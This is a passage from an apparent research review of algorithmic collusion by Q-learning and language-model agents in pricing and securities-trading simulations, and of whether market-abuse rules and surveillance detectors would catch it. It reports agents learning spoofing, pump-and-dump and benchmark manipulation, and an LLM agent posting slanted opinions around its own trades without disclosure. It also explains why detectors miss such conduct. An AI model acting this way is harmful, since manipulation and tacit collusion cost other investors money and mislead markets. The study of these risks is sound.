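The index is 0 under competition and 1 under full collusion. In this market the competitive profit is about 0.223 per firm and the monopoly profit about 0.338, so a profit of 0.32 gives an index of 0.85, the average in the main experiment. The average stayed between 0.70 and 0.90 across a wide range of learning settings, and fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four.

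Calvano and colleagues tested whether prices stayed high because the agents were bad at spotting profitable price cuts. Once the agents had settled, the researchers made one of them cut its price for a single period, then let both continue with what they had learned. The rival cut its own price in the next period, to about 1.54 if both had been charging 1.78, for example. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases the forced cut lost money overall, so the agents weren't overlooking an easy gain. Agents with no memory of past prices had no way to punish a price cut, and they earned only slightly more than the competitive profit.

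### Faster learners and language models

The agents needed from about 400,000 to several million periods to settle, which is years of trading if a period lasts a few minutes. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) used a newer method, soft actor-critic, which can set any price in a range instead of choosing from a fixed set. These agents could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods. But only 36% of simulations produced punishments strong enough to make a one-period price cut unprofitable, so the faster method seems less reliable.

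The choice of learning method can also remove the effect. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard learning methods in every combination, in a market with identical products where the cheaper seller gets all the customers. After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings ended near the competitive price. The clearest exception was a method called UCB, which raises its estimates for prices it has rarely tried. Two UCB sellers kept the price at 0.93 on a scale from cost (0) to the highest permitted price (1). Q-learning was not among the seven methods. Calvano and colleagues had also tested identical products, and their Q-learning agents still reached an index above 0.77, so the difference in results is probably due more to the algorithms than to the products.

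Language models avoid the training problem because they can read a price history and propose a price without having practised in that market. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) was an early experiment with pricing by such models. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that the wording of the instructions in that experiment affected how high prices went, but prices stayed above the competitive level.

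Keppo and colleagues then varied the sellers. They ran their agents on the open model DeepSeek-R1 and instructed them to maximise profit over either a long horizon ("patient") or a short one ("myopic").

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient | 22% |
| Two myopic | about 0% |
| One patient, one myopic | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to past prices | 7% |
| One patient, one Q-learning agent that keeps learning | 8% |
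| One patient, one Q-learning agent that has stopped learning | 2% |
| One large and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |

Most differences between the sellers weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it. Keppo and colleagues found that three sellers took longer to coordinate than two but could end up charging higher prices. This is odd because economists normally expect a third competitor to lower prices.

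How a firm connects the model to the market also affects prices. When Bichler and colleagues gave language models the full record of past prices, including the rival's, and asked for a new price each period, two sellers using these models kept prices high even with identical products. In another arrangement, the models received a summary of their results and produced a set of probabilities over prices, which the seller used for the next 25 periods. Two sellers using this arrangement moved towards competition. An auditor who inspected only the model and its instructions could therefore miss what determined the price.

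### Two traders with the same private information

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, took the question to a simulated securities market. In each period, a new asset, such as an option about to expire, trades once and then pays out its true value. The market has four kinds of participant:

- Two informed speculators know exactly what the asset will pay. These are the learning agents.
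- A noise trader buys or sells a random amount for reasons unrelated to the asset's value.
- Information-insensitive investors, such as pension funds hedging a risk, buy when the price is below the asset's long-run average value and sell when it is above. A parameter $\xi$ measures how strongly they respond.
- A market maker sees the combined order of the speculators and the noise trader, but not who sent what. It sets a price that balances two aims, keeping its own holdings small and staying close to the true value, and it estimates what orders reveal about value from the last 10,000 periods.

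Each speculator observes the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price. It doesn't observe the other speculator's orders and has no information that a competitor exists. It chooses among 15 order sizes, and its Q-table has 46,500 entries.

Trading less can pay because a speculator's purchases raise the price that both speculators pay. When there are many information-insensitive investors ($\xi = 500$), each unit bought raises the price by about 0.002. Suppose the asset is worth 1 more than average. Leaving out noise, the model then gives these results:

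| | Units each buys | Price rise | Profit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 167 and 167 | 0.667 | 55.6 and 55.6 |
| Cartel | 125 and 125 | 0.500 | 62.5 and 62.5 |
| One breaks from the cartel | 187.5 and 125 | 0.625 | 70.3 and 46.9 |

Both speculators do better if both hold back, but each is tempted to buy more while the other holds back.

Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each set of market conditions. With little noise and many information-insensitive investors, the profit index averaged about 0.75. The gain in money was smaller than that figure may suggest. The agents earned about 10% more than competing speculators would in this market, where even a perfect cartel would earn only 12.5% more. In Calvano's market, full collusion would have raised profits by about half.

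### Collusion through price triggers

When there is little noise, a speculator can tell from the price what the other one did. If the asset is worth 1 more than average and its price rises by 0.625 instead of 0.5, somebody bought more than the cartel amount. Economic theory has long described how people could use this information to collude through a price-trigger strategy. Everyone trades cautiously until the price moves further than cautious trading would move it, then trades at the competitive level for a while before returning to caution. The threat of lower profits deters each trader from exceeding the cartel amount.

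A Q-learning agent can't reason about threats, but it can arrive at the same behaviour:

1. Early on, both agents choose orders at random. Large orders do well against a rival that is trading at random, so their estimated values rise.
2. As random choices become rarer, both agents use large orders against each other. Profits fall, and over many periods the estimates for large orders fall too, whatever the previous price was.
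3. In situations where the last price moved only moderately, those estimates eventually drop below the estimates for small orders. Both agents then trade cautiously and earn more. The price again moves only moderately, which brings them back to the same situation and reinforces the caution.
4. After a strong price move, large orders still have the highest estimates, so both agents trade hard. This works as a punishment, although neither agent has any notion of punishing.

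Dou and colleagues checked this in three ways. They first disturbed the price with an unexpected noise order. When the order was 0.25% of a speculator's average order, the agents did not react. At 2.5%, 11.5% and 15%, they traded harder in the next period by similar amounts, as one would expect if the price had crossed a threshold. The reaction was much weaker in the period after that.

In a repeat of the forced-deviation test, one speculator was made to trade more for a single period, and it gained at the other's expense. In the next period, both traded more aggressively and earned less than usual.

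The most convincing check was to stop the agents from seeing the previous price. The profit index then fell to zero, so the extra profit depended on the agents using that price to monitor past trading.

### Collusion through a shared learning bias

Dou and colleagues then made the noise trader's typical order about as large as a speculator's. The speculators could now infer very little from the price about each other's trades, and they stopped reacting to unusual prices. They still earned more than competing speculators would, and the index rose further as noise increased.

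Separate agents come to earn collusive profits because of how they learn from bad luck. If the noise trader buys $u$ units and each unit raises the price by $\lambda$, a speculator buying $x$ units loses $\lambda u x$. A larger order is therefore more exposed to noise.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large order earns 60 on average and a small one 55. After a run of bad luck, the agent's estimate for the large order falls to 50. The agent switches to small orders and rarely tries a large one again, so the estimate stays at 50. If good luck had instead raised the estimate to 70, the agent would have kept placing large orders, and the estimate would have drifted back to 60. Underestimates therefore tend to persist, while overestimates get corrected. This bias affects large orders most because their results vary most, so the agent ends up trading too cautiously.

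A lone agent with this bias would lose some profit. When two agents share it, each trades cautiously, which leaves the other a better price, and both earn more than they would under competition. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", in contrast to the "artificial intelligence" of price triggers.

In the forced-deviation test here, the speculator that traded more gained and the other lost, as before. But this time the other speculator did nothing unusual in the next period, and the deviating one went back to its smaller orders because a single good result wasn't enough to change its estimates.

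The list of permitted orders probably contributes to this result. The agents could choose only from slightly below the cartel order to slightly above the competitive one, so being too cautious could never lose them much profit. Under the same price formula, two agents choosing at random from this list would have an index of about 0.68. The reported profit of about 54 per speculator implies an index of roughly 0.8, so the agents did lean towards caution, but learning accounts for only part of the index. Allowing much smaller orders would show whether the bias stops near the cartel level or continues past it. The list is less of a concern for price triggers, since agents that could not see the past price learned to trade at an index of zero from the same list.

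Which mechanism appeared depended on the market:

| | Little noise | Much noise |
|---|---|---|
| **Many information-insensitive investors** | Price triggers | Shared learning bias |
| **Few information-insensitive investors** | Shared learning bias | Shared learning bias |

In the bottom row, the market maker concentrates on working out the asset's value from the orders it receives. Speculators have to trade cautiously to avoid revealing their information, so even a little noise dominates the price, which makes it a poor way for them to monitor one another.

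Price triggers also required a very quiet market. They prevailed when the typical noise order was below about 3 units, compared with over 100 for a speculator's typical order. When the typical noise order was above about 20 units, nearly all the simulations ended with the learning bias.

The two mechanisms respond differently to possible remedies. Making the agents less patient weakened price triggers but had little effect on the learning bias. Adding more speculators reduced both kinds of collusion. Dou and colleagues warn that limiting an agent's memory or complexity, which might prevent price triggers, could worsen the bias.

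### Does this deserve the name "collusion"?

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that "collusion" means a secret agreement and suggests wrongdoing, while Dou and colleagues themselves say there was no agreement, communication or intent.

Dou and colleagues define collusion by the agents' behaviour. The agents must earn more than they would under competition, and each must be able to gain in the short run by deviating at the others' expense. Both mechanisms meet this definition. But Dou and colleagues accept that the learning bias might not count as collusion under Calvano and colleagues' definition, because nothing punishes a deviation. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal connotations.

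Brown has a point about ordinary usage, especially for the learning bias, where two agents make the same mistake and happen to benefit. But a different name wouldn't change the prices that other investors pay. The name matters more for the law, and how the law treats collusion without an agreement is a separate question.

### Effects on prices and liquidity

Under both mechanisms, more collusion made prices less informative, reduced liquidity and increased mispricing (the gap between the price and the asset's true value). In the example with $\xi = 500$, if both speculators always cut their orders by the same proportion, an index of 0.75 would correspond to orders 12.5% below the competitive level. The price would then move 58% of the way from its average to the true value instead of 67%, making the remaining error a quarter larger.

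Dou and colleagues measure price informativeness by comparing the variation in the speculators' combined orders with the variation in the noise trader's orders. If the speculators' orders were 12.5% smaller, this measure would fall by about 23%. They base their measure of liquidity on how much the market maker's own position changes when a noise order arrives. When speculators place smaller orders, an order of a given size suggests a larger difference in value, so the market maker moves the price further and ends up with a larger position.

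With many information-insensitive investors and little noise, each speculator earned about 54 per period, and those investors lost about 108. Competing speculators would have earned about 49 each, so most of the profit came from knowing more than the investors did. With much noise, the investors lost about 88 and the noise trader about 20. The market maker roughly broke even in both cases, so it had no losses to complain about.

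### Would real trading systems learn this?

The trading agents took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one period per second during US trading hours, that is about three and a half years to more than 8,000 years. Yang (2025), in workshop slides with the same title as the paper, asks whether firms train their systems for that long, whether they have enough data, and whether market conditions would stay the same during training.

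Dou and colleagues reply that firms train such systems in simulated markets before using them in real ones. Computing time is no obstacle, since a full experiment of 1,000 simulations took at most six hours on 400 processor cores. But training in simulation does not resolve Yang's point about changing conditions, because an agent may face rivals and prices that were not in its simulator.

When Calvano and colleagues paired trained pricing agents with new partners, the profit index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time. Price triggers would probably suffer a similar setback, because they depend on how a particular rival responds. An agent that has learned to avoid large orders doesn't depend on its partner in this way, so the learning bias might carry over to a new market more easily. Pairing trained traders with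 new rivals would be a simple way to test this.

Another objection is that real trading systems are more sophisticated than Q-learning. Dou and colleagues chose it because it is transparent and many stronger methods build on it. They report that their results hold across a range of learning settings and when the market maker uses Q-learning. But the pricing results of Bichler and colleagues show that a different algorithm can change the outcome a lot, so it would be risky to assume that other methods behave the same way.

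In a March 2025 version of the paper, Dou and colleagues explain that the speculators all used the same algorithm with the same settings. They say that this similarity helps both kinds of collusion but isn't strictly necessary, and that real firms may end up with similar systems because they build on similar models. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) says that markets can produce good prices from naive traders whose mistakes are independent, but that agents trained on similar data may all make the same mistake.

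Dou and colleagues also argue that no firm would want to upgrade to a better algorithm, because its rivals would follow and everyone's profits would shrink. This is hard to accept because, in the noisy market, a speculator that traded more gained immediately and its rival did not respond. A firm with a better algorithm could therefore profit at least until the others caught up. Firms would give up that profit only if they showed mutual restraint, which the model was not meant to assume.

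### Evidence from real markets

The main field evidence comes from petrol stations in Germany. According to Keppo and colleagues, Assad and others (2024) found that algorithmic pricing raised margins only when all local competitors had adopted it. This fits the laboratory results, in which collusion needs more than one suitable participant. It also suggests that pricing software does not raise a station's margin by itself.

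Researchers can't tell from margins alone how the software produced the increase. Stations might have been punishing each other's price cuts, or their software might have shared a bias against cutting prices. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to see how a station responds when a rival changes its price for an unrelated reason, or get access to the software and run a forced-deviation test. Petrol stations also post their prices publicly, whereas the speculators in Dou's market had to infer each other's trades from a noisy price.

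The evidence is even thinner for language models. Delta Air Lines has announced that it uses generative AI to set some domestic fares, but Keppo and colleagues think such systems are too new to have produced enough public data to be useful. In securities markets, the field studies that Dou and colleagues cite include work from the 1990s on whether Nasdaq dealers colluded, which long predates current learning agents. The evidence for collusion among learning traders therefore comes from simulations.

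### When there is no punishment to observe

Price triggers leave some trace in trading records. After an unusual price move, several firms trade more aggressively at the same time and then pull back together. An investigator could search for that pattern but could easily misread it, because the firms are competing normally when they trade aggressively, and the harm occurs in the calmer periods in between.

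When collusive profits come from the learning bias, each agent places real orders, lets them trade and never reacts to its rival. Its orders are somewhat smaller than they would be under competition, but a cautious trader's orders would be too. To recognise them as too small, an investigator would have to know what the agent knew about the asset's value, how strongly its orders moved the price and how much it would have bought under competition, none of which is directly in the order book.

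A forced-deviation test could also mislead an investigator who treats retaliation as the sign of collusion. In the noisy market the rival does not retaliate, so the investigator would find no collusion even though both agents were earning collusive profits. The forced deviation's profit is the useful clue, because an agent that keeps passing up a profitable change in its own behaviour isn't competing as hard as it could. Regret-based audits test for this.

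## Which learned behaviours fall outside the official lists

Most schemes that agents have learned in simulation are already on regulators' lists of manipulative practices. The main exception is collusive profit, especially when it comes from a shared learning bias. This conduct may also be legal, in which case the lack of an alert is arguably not an error.

### What the lists contain

Annex I of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), the Market Abuse Regulation, contains nine indicators of manipulation. Seven concern orders and trades:

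- orders or trades that make up a large share of the day's volume, particularly if they change the price significantly
- orders or trades that change the price significantly and come from someone with a large position
- trades that leave the real owner of the security unchanged
- reversals of position within a short period that make up a large share of the day's volume
- trading within a short time span that causes a price change which later reverses
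- orders that change the best bid or offer, or the general look of the book, and disappear before they execute
- trading around the time of a reference price calculation that affects the result

The other two concern false information and biased recommendations from people who trade at around the same time, or from people linked to them. According to the annex, its indicators are "non-exhaustive" and are not necessarily manipulation in themselves.

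Annex II of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/522* links these indicators to about 25 named practices, including spoofing, pump and dump, and moving an empty cargo ship to give a false impression of a commodity's supply. In the regulation's opening paragraphs, the European Commission states that this list is also not exhaustive and that its examples are not manipulation in themselves.

Many of the descriptions include a purpose. "Marking the close", for example, means trading "deliberately" at the reference time "in an effort to" move or hold the reference price. The descriptions only illustrate Article 12 of the main regulation, which covers conduct by its likely effect, so they probably wouldn't exclude an agent that has merely learned which trades are profitable, even though a literal reading might. One entry is called "placing orders with no intention of executing them", but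 its text requires only that the orders disappear before execution and are likely to mislead.

An update to Annex II took effect on 5 August 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulations on disclosures and trading under MAR published in OJ* (2026), a law firm's bulletin. The update adds no new named practice but changes the existing indicators. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../* (2026) allows firms and authorities to apply them over periods shorter or longer than a day, a change made partly because of algorithmic trading. A partial reversal of a price change can now count as a reversal. Authorities may also consider traders who have no large position but would gain from a price change in some other way.

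The main American list considered here is much shorter. Under FINRA's *5210. Publication of Transactions and Quotations*, a firm may publish a bid or offer only if it believes the quotation is genuine, and a supplementary paragraph requires reasonable cause for that belief. Another paragraph requires firms to guard against related algorithms repeatedly trading with each other. A third prohibits two patterns of "disruptive quoting and trading":

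1. A trader enters several limit orders at various prices on one side of the market, supply or demand changes, the trader executes an order on the other side, and then cancels the original orders.
2. A trader narrows the spread with a new order, then trades in the opposite direction against someone who has joined the new price.

FINRA's ban applies when either of its two patterns occurs frequently, even if the events occur in a different order or on different exchanges. FINRA's *Disruptive Quoting and Trading Activity* (2017) points out that the ban has no express intent element, which makes it better suited to learning agents than the US spoofing statute in that respect. But it is narrow in other respects. A trader who posts a single bid for 200 shares and cancels it after selling does not fit the first pattern, which requires several orders at various prices, whereas the EU description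 of spoofing covers "multiple or large" orders. The FINRA rule doesn't describe its patterns as non-exhaustive, but according to the 2017 notice, they do not limit what FINRA can pursue under older rules.

### A broad ban does not produce an alert

Conduct can be illegal without appearing on the EU lists, because the lists are not exhaustive. A prosecutor can apply Article 12's phrase "any other behaviour" to a scheme that nobody had imagined when legislators wrote the article.

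A detector can't work from a phrase as general as "any other behaviour". Somebody has to choose measurements, such as the size of an order and the time before its cancellation, and set thresholds for them. A programmer can start from the indicator about orders removed before execution, but to detect "any other behaviour" they would first have to decide which records might show it.

The law can cover a new form of manipulation that a firm's surveillance software doesn't check for. Adding more general language to the law wouldn't close this gap. A firm that keeps its order records can search them later, but only after someone has worked out what to search for.

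### Sorting the experimental results

The table sorts the learned behaviours by how closely they match a listed practice. It leaves out the simulated trader of Martínez-Miranda and colleagues because spoofing and pinging were among its available actions from the start.

| Learned behaviour | Nearest listed practice | Sign a surveillance team would look for | Was the sign present? |
|---|---|---|---|
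| **Listed practice, without human intent** | | | |
| Spoofing with ordinary order commands | Layering and spoofing | Large bids that disappear after a sale | Yes, judging by a recogniser's scores |
| Buying to set off trend followers, then selling | Pump and dump | Heavy buying, a rise as others follow, then a sale | Yes |
| Trading at a loss to move a benchmark | Cross-product manipulation | Losing trades that benefit an outside holding | Yes, for anyone who could see the holding |
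| **Listed practice in an unfamiliar form** | | | |
| Round trip that profits from price impact | Pump and dump | A marked price rise during the buying, then a reversal | Position reversed, but noise hid the price rise |
| Slanted social media posts | Pump and dump, or spreading false information | Misleading posts around the poster's own trades | Partly |
| **No listed counterpart** | | | |
| Collusion through price triggers | None | Traders becoming aggressive together after an unusual price | Yes, but no list includes this sign |
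| Collusion through a shared learning bias | None | Orders smaller than competition would produce | Yes, but only with knowledge of the asset's value |

### Old practices, rediscovered

Mizuta's program comes closest to a listed practice, pump and dump. It bought heavily, waited for trend followers to raise the price further and sold. In the EU description, someone who already holds an asset buys more, attracts other buyers (the trend followers in Mizuta's case) and sells out at an artificially high price.

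The program also fits "momentum ignition", which means starting or worsening a trend to trade at a better price. The European Commission suggests a high ratio of cancelled orders as a further sign of this practice. Mizuta's program could only buy, sell or wait, so a rule based on cancellations might have missed it even though the practice is on the list.

Byrd's spoofing agent is just as familiar. In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and Garcia-Arenas (2024) modelled a limit order book and derived conditions for testing whether a trading algorithm will learn to spoof. In their results, the algorithm spoofed more often as the market maker became more tolerant of inventory risk, the risk of losses on the securities it holds. A firm might change that tolerance for ordinary business reasons without realising that this could affect how much its algorithm spoofs.

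The benchmark manipulator that Shearer and Rauterberg trained used a strategy similar to marking the close, but its benchmark was an average over all trades, so there was no single moment to watch. A rule that covered only the last few minutes of trading would apply to little of this conduct. The EU list still covers it in several places. One entry is cross-product manipulation, which means trading one instrument to influence the price of a related one, and another includes trades that shift the day's weighted average price. Article 12 also bans any behaviour that manipulates a benchmark's calculation.

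These schemes are all old ways of making money; the new part is that no person chose them. That matters a great deal for a US spoofing case, but much less for a detector, which works from orders and trades and needs no evidence of intent.

### Familiar schemes that look different

The round trip that Tsaknaki and colleagues studied also ends with a sale at a raised price, but their model has no other buyers to attract. This difference from Mizuta's result is probably smaller than it looks. In a real market, a purchase has a lasting effect on the price mainly because other people revise their bids and offers after seeing it, so a real version of the scheme would depend on the people the model leaves out. That would make it a very small pump and dump, and European law could probably treat it as one. An American case under Section 9(a) of the Securities Exchange Act would be harder, because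 it requires a purpose of inducing others to trade.

The scheme is hard for surveillance to detect because it operates on a small scale. In the two-speed version, 18 purchases raised the price by about 0.0015 in total. Even at the lowest volatility tested, random shocks over those 18 steps had a standard deviation of about 0.0085, so one round trip would show no significant price change. To distinguish the average rise from chance, an analyst would need roughly 120 similar round trips by the same trader, and would have to know which ones to group together.

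The final sale doesn't help much either. If the learned policy makes 20 equal purchases and sells everything in one order, that sale reverses only about 7% of the price rise under the same formula. The 2026 update clarifies that a partial reversal can count, but this one would be almost invisible in a price chart. Buying for a while and finishing with no position is also a poor clue, since many honest traders do the same every day.

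The slanted posts in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* also clearly match a listed behaviour, because EU law covers spreading false or misleading information about a security. That offence depends on what a person knew or ought to have known, a test that is hard to apply when one program chooses the tone and another writes the words. But EU law also treats it as manipulation to take a position, voice an opinion in the media and profit from the effect without properly disclosing the conflict of interest, whether or not the opinion is false.

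Nothing in the experiment would have produced such a disclosure. Byrd's instructions cast the language model as "an opinionated stock analyst" and did not mention the agent's holdings. One post accused other traders of a pump and dump. A filter that searched only for enthusiastic claims about a stock would miss posts like that, so a link between the account that posts and the account that trades is a more useful sign. The agent posted after each trading decision, which would make the timing easy to see. Byrd reported the agent's profits but not how often the tone of its posts matched its position, so it is unclear how strongly tone would have linked the two accounts.

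The agents that Byrd trained against a spoofing recogniser may also belong in this group, if their remaining profit came from misleading bids that the recogniser missed.

### Collusion by holding back

Annex II mentions colluding parties several times, but they always do something conspicuous. They buy together after a company's shares first go on sale, trade with each other to create an appearance of activity, or hide who owns a security. The colluding agents that Dou and colleagues studied trade a little less than they would under competition, which is harder to notice.

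The nearest provisions don't fit well. Article 12 covers people "acting in collaboration" to secure a dominant position over supply or demand, but separate agents that exchange no messages are hard to describe as collaborating. An "abusive squeeze" can involve withholding an asset, but it also requires a dominant position and victims who are obliged to deliver or receive the asset. Another entry covers artificially wide spreads that result from an abuse of market power. That might apply to market makers that learned to quote wide spreads, but Dou's speculators only chose how much to buy or sell, while a separate market maker set the price.

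Not all conduct missing from the official lists is new. Economists described price-trigger collusion long before these experiments, and a competition lawyer would recognise its pattern of restraint and punishment. The shared learning bias is more likely to be new, because the agents don't monitor each other or punish deviations.

This behaviour may not be entirely new, since a human trader can also become too cautious after a few bad losses. The unusual part is that several copies of one algorithm share the mistake and all profit from it. So far, the evidence for this comes from one family of simulations.

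The known cases may overstate how often agents rediscover old schemes, because researchers find it easier to recognise behaviour that already has a name. Byrd used a recogniser trained on spoofing, and Mizuta examined a winning list of trades and saw a pump and dump. If either agent had found a profitable distortion that resembled nothing familiar, it might have passed for skilful trading. Dou and colleagues could find an unfamiliar kind of collusion without knowing in advance what it would look like, because they compared profits with a calculated competitive level.

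### Is collusion without an agreement legal?

Competition law generally permits tacit collusion, in which competitors keep profits high without agreeing to do so. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act applies only where there is a contract, combination or conspiracy, and the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful" in its 1993 Brooke Group judgment. EU competition law also covers "concerted practices" that fall short of a full agreement, but it leaves each firm free to adapt independently to its rivals' behaviour.

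On that basis, two firms that independently train agents with the same bias have probably not broken competition law. Price triggers look more suspicious because each agent responds to what the other has done, but responding in this way does not amount to an agreement. That could change if the firms discussed their settings or knowingly used a common supplier to coordinate their trading.

Market abuse law is a separate question, because Article 12 doesn't require an agreement. It might apply because collusion holds the price further from the asset's true value than competition would, which is arguably an "artificial level". On a cautious reading of the text, the case against applying it seems stronger. Every order is real, nobody has a duty to trade as much as possible, and informed traders ordinarily limit their orders to avoid revealing what they know. If trading too little were manipulation,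 a court would need a way to decide how much was enough.

If one firm ran both agents, there could be no agreement between firms for competition law to prohibit. But Article 12's provision on dominant positions covers a person acting alone as well as people acting together, so the lack of collaboration would no longer be an obstacle. The authorities would still have to prove dominance and an effect on prices or trading conditions.

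### False negatives when the law is unsettled

A detector's false negative count depends on which behaviours count as abuse. In a hypothetical test of 100 simulated episodes, 40 involve spoofing and 60 involve collusion through a shared learning bias. A detector flags 36 of the spoofing episodes and none of the others. Its recall is 90% if only spoofing counts as abuse, but 36% if the collusion counts too.

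A compliance officer could reasonably use the first figure, because a firm's duty is to find illegal conduct. A regulator considering a change in the law has more reason to look at the second. Combining the two kinds of episode in one unexplained figure would mislead both, so a tester should state which episodes are illegal, which are harmful and which are in dispute.

"Harmful" also needs a definition. In Dou's simulations, the less informed investors would have lost nearly as much if the speculators had competed instead of colluding, so counting their entire loss as harm from collusion would greatly overstate the harm. The tester has to calculate what would have happened under competition, which is possible in a simulation but much harder in a real market.

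Firms must still look for conduct whose legal status is uncertain, because the reporting duty in Article 16 of the Market Abuse Regulation covers orders and trades that "could constitute" manipulation. An alert on disputed conduct has some value even if the analyst decides not to report it, since a court or regulator may later disagree.

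## How past cases shape surveillance rules and training data

A detector's measurements and thresholds often come from past cases. After a regulator brings a case, developers write a rule to catch similar conduct or use the case as a labelled example to train a model. Trading Technologies' *Guide to Trade Surveillance Models* (2025) describes surveillance software that has more than eighty models and scores all activity by its "similarity to actual regulatory cases". This is a sensible way to catch people who repeat a known scheme, but published cases are a small and unrepresentative sample of abuse.

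### From a suspicious trade to a published case

Comerton-Forde and Putniņš (2014), in *Stock Price Manipulation*, studied traders who push up a share's closing price, typically by buying heavily in the last minutes of the day. Regulators may find this conduct when software flags an unusual price or volume, or when a complaint or an investigation into the trader's other activity exposes trades that raised no alert. Some of the prosecuted trades took place on days when the price fell towards the close despite the manipulator's buying.

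Surveillance will probably miss conduct that looks ordinary and gives nobody an obvious reason to complain, such as the collusion that Dou and colleagues simulated.

Regulators also drop many of the suspicions they investigate. Honest traders can produce the same pattern of trades as a manipulator, so a case often depends on a recorded phone call or an email that reveals intent. Without that evidence, a regulator may only warn the trader. A learning agent leaves no such calls or emails, so it would be especially hard to build a case over its conduct where the law requires intent.

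Successful cases can take years. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš searched US and Canadian legal records from January 1997 to January 2009, but the latest manipulated day in their sample was in 2005. They also had to exclude cases whose records did not identify the shares and dates. This left 184 instances of manipulation, each a particular share on a particular day, from eight legal cases. A model trained on them would therefore have closer to eight independent examples than 184.

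Spoofing cases are scarce too. Milbank's *Spoofing under US and UK law* counts 61 CFTC enforcement actions and 15 criminal cases over derivatives between 2011, when the US ban took effect, and June 2021. By comparison, the US crude oil futures market alone generated about 9.4 billion order and trade messages in one year, according to Verhulst's *Market manipulation in a high-frequency context* (2024).

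### Estimating how much goes unprosecuted

The number of cases depends on both how common abuse is and how often regulators catch it:

$$P(\text{observed case}) = P(\text{abuse}) \times P(\text{detection} \mid \text{abuse})$$

In the study of closing prices, regulators had prosecuted manipulation on about 0.004% of stock-days (one stock on one day). That figure is consistent with manipulation occurring on 0.01% of stock-days and regulators catching 40% of it, or with manipulation occurring on 1% of stock-days and regulators catching 0.4%.

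Detection-controlled estimation is a statistical method for separating the chance that abuse occurs from the chance that it is detected. It needs at least one variable that affects one of these but not the other. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš illustrate this with 100 imaginary people, half with a high IQ and half with a low IQ. Each half contains 10 manipulators, and regulators catch nine of the low-IQ manipulators but only one of the high-IQ ones. Someone who counted only prosecutions would conclude that 10% of people are manipulators, when the true figure is 20%.

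Now suppose that all the manipulators, and nobody else, have a low aversion to risk. In the low-IQ group, regulators have prosecuted nine of the ten people with this trait, which suggests that about 90% of people with the trait are manipulators. Ten people in the high-IQ group also have the trait, so about nine of them would be expected to be manipulators. The new total is 18, much closer to the true 20.

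The actual model estimates the chance of manipulation and the chance of detection together. The end of a quarter, for example, gives fund managers a reason to inflate the prices of shares they hold. A price jump that reverses the next morning can attract a regulator's attention, but it happens only after the trader has decided to manipulate, so it helps to separate the chance of detection from the chance of manipulation.

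On these estimates, manipulators had distorted about 1.1% of closing prices. For each prosecuted instance, regulators had missed or not prosecuted another 308 to 326. That ratio implies a prosecution rate of about 0.3%, although the paper gives 0.4%, apparently calculated from rounded figures.

The 0.3% figure combines detection with prosecution, so the recall of surveillance software could be higher. Some of the missing cases may have raised alerts that regulators could not turn into a prosecution. But other results suggest that the alerts themselves were weak. On the 1% of stock-days with the highest estimated probability of manipulation, the estimated chance of detection through an alert averaged 0.06%, compared with 4.5% on other days. Trading near the close looked no different between the two groups. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš think manipulators choose conditions in which they are unlikely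 to be caught and trade less aggressively to avoid attention.

The method can also estimate types of manipulation that regulators have never prosecuted, but only if they share traits with the prosecuted ones. If regulators prosecuted only fund managers, the model could still be used to infer that some options traders with similar characteristics were manipulators. A learning agent's shares, timing and reasons for distorting prices might differ from those of prosecuted manipulators. The 1.1% estimate is therefore weak evidence of how common unfamiliar kinds of abuse are, and it covers only closing prices on four North American exchanges around the turn of the century.

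### Writing a rule from a case

A rule-based detector raises an alert when a record meets conditions that somebody has written down. Brogaard, Li and Yang (2023), in *Does High Frequency Market Manipulation Harm Market Quality?*, show how court cases can lead to such conditions. They drew on US prosecutions, including those of Coscia and Bases, to define spoofing in Canadian share-trading records. Under their definition, a bid counts as a spoofing order if it meets all six of these conditions:

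1. The trader eventually deletes the bid.
2. The bid is higher than the best existing bid.
3. It arrives within one second after a genuine sell order from the same trader.
4. It is larger than that sell order.
5. The trader cancels it within one second after the sell order trades or is cancelled.
6. The trader does not buy anything during the second in which the bid arrives.

The 200-share bid described at the start would not meet this test's conditions on price and sequence, because its owner posted it at 101.00, just below the best bid of 101.01, and placed the sell order afterwards. Yet the bid misleads other traders in the way that spoofing does. Lee, Eom and Park (2013) found spoofing orders deep in the order book in Korean data, and the price condition would exclude those too.

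Brogaard and colleagues chose strict conditions to avoid counting honest market makers, who also cancel many orders. They acknowledge that their method undercounts spoofing, but still found an average of 128 attempted spoofing orders per share per day, five of them successful. Strict conditions make sense for measuring the effects of spoofing, but a surveillance team using them would miss many variants of spoofing.

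Traders can also change their behaviour once they learn what regulators are looking for. In the five days after the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced a manipulation case, spoofing fell in Canadian shares that also trade in the US, relative to shares listed only in Canada. Brogaard and colleagues plausibly interpret this as deterrence, but their conditions for identifying spoofing can't distinguish a trader who has stopped from one who now waits two seconds before cancelling orders.

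Commercial software has the same problem with thresholds. Trading Technologies lets its customers adjust some of its rules and sets others itself. Some of these rules, such as those for abnormal orders and unusual price movements, look for outliers rather than a particular scheme. They could catch an unfamiliar scheme if it involved unusually large orders or price changes, but they would be much less useful against agents that collude by trading slightly less than they would if they were competing.

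### Training a model on past cases

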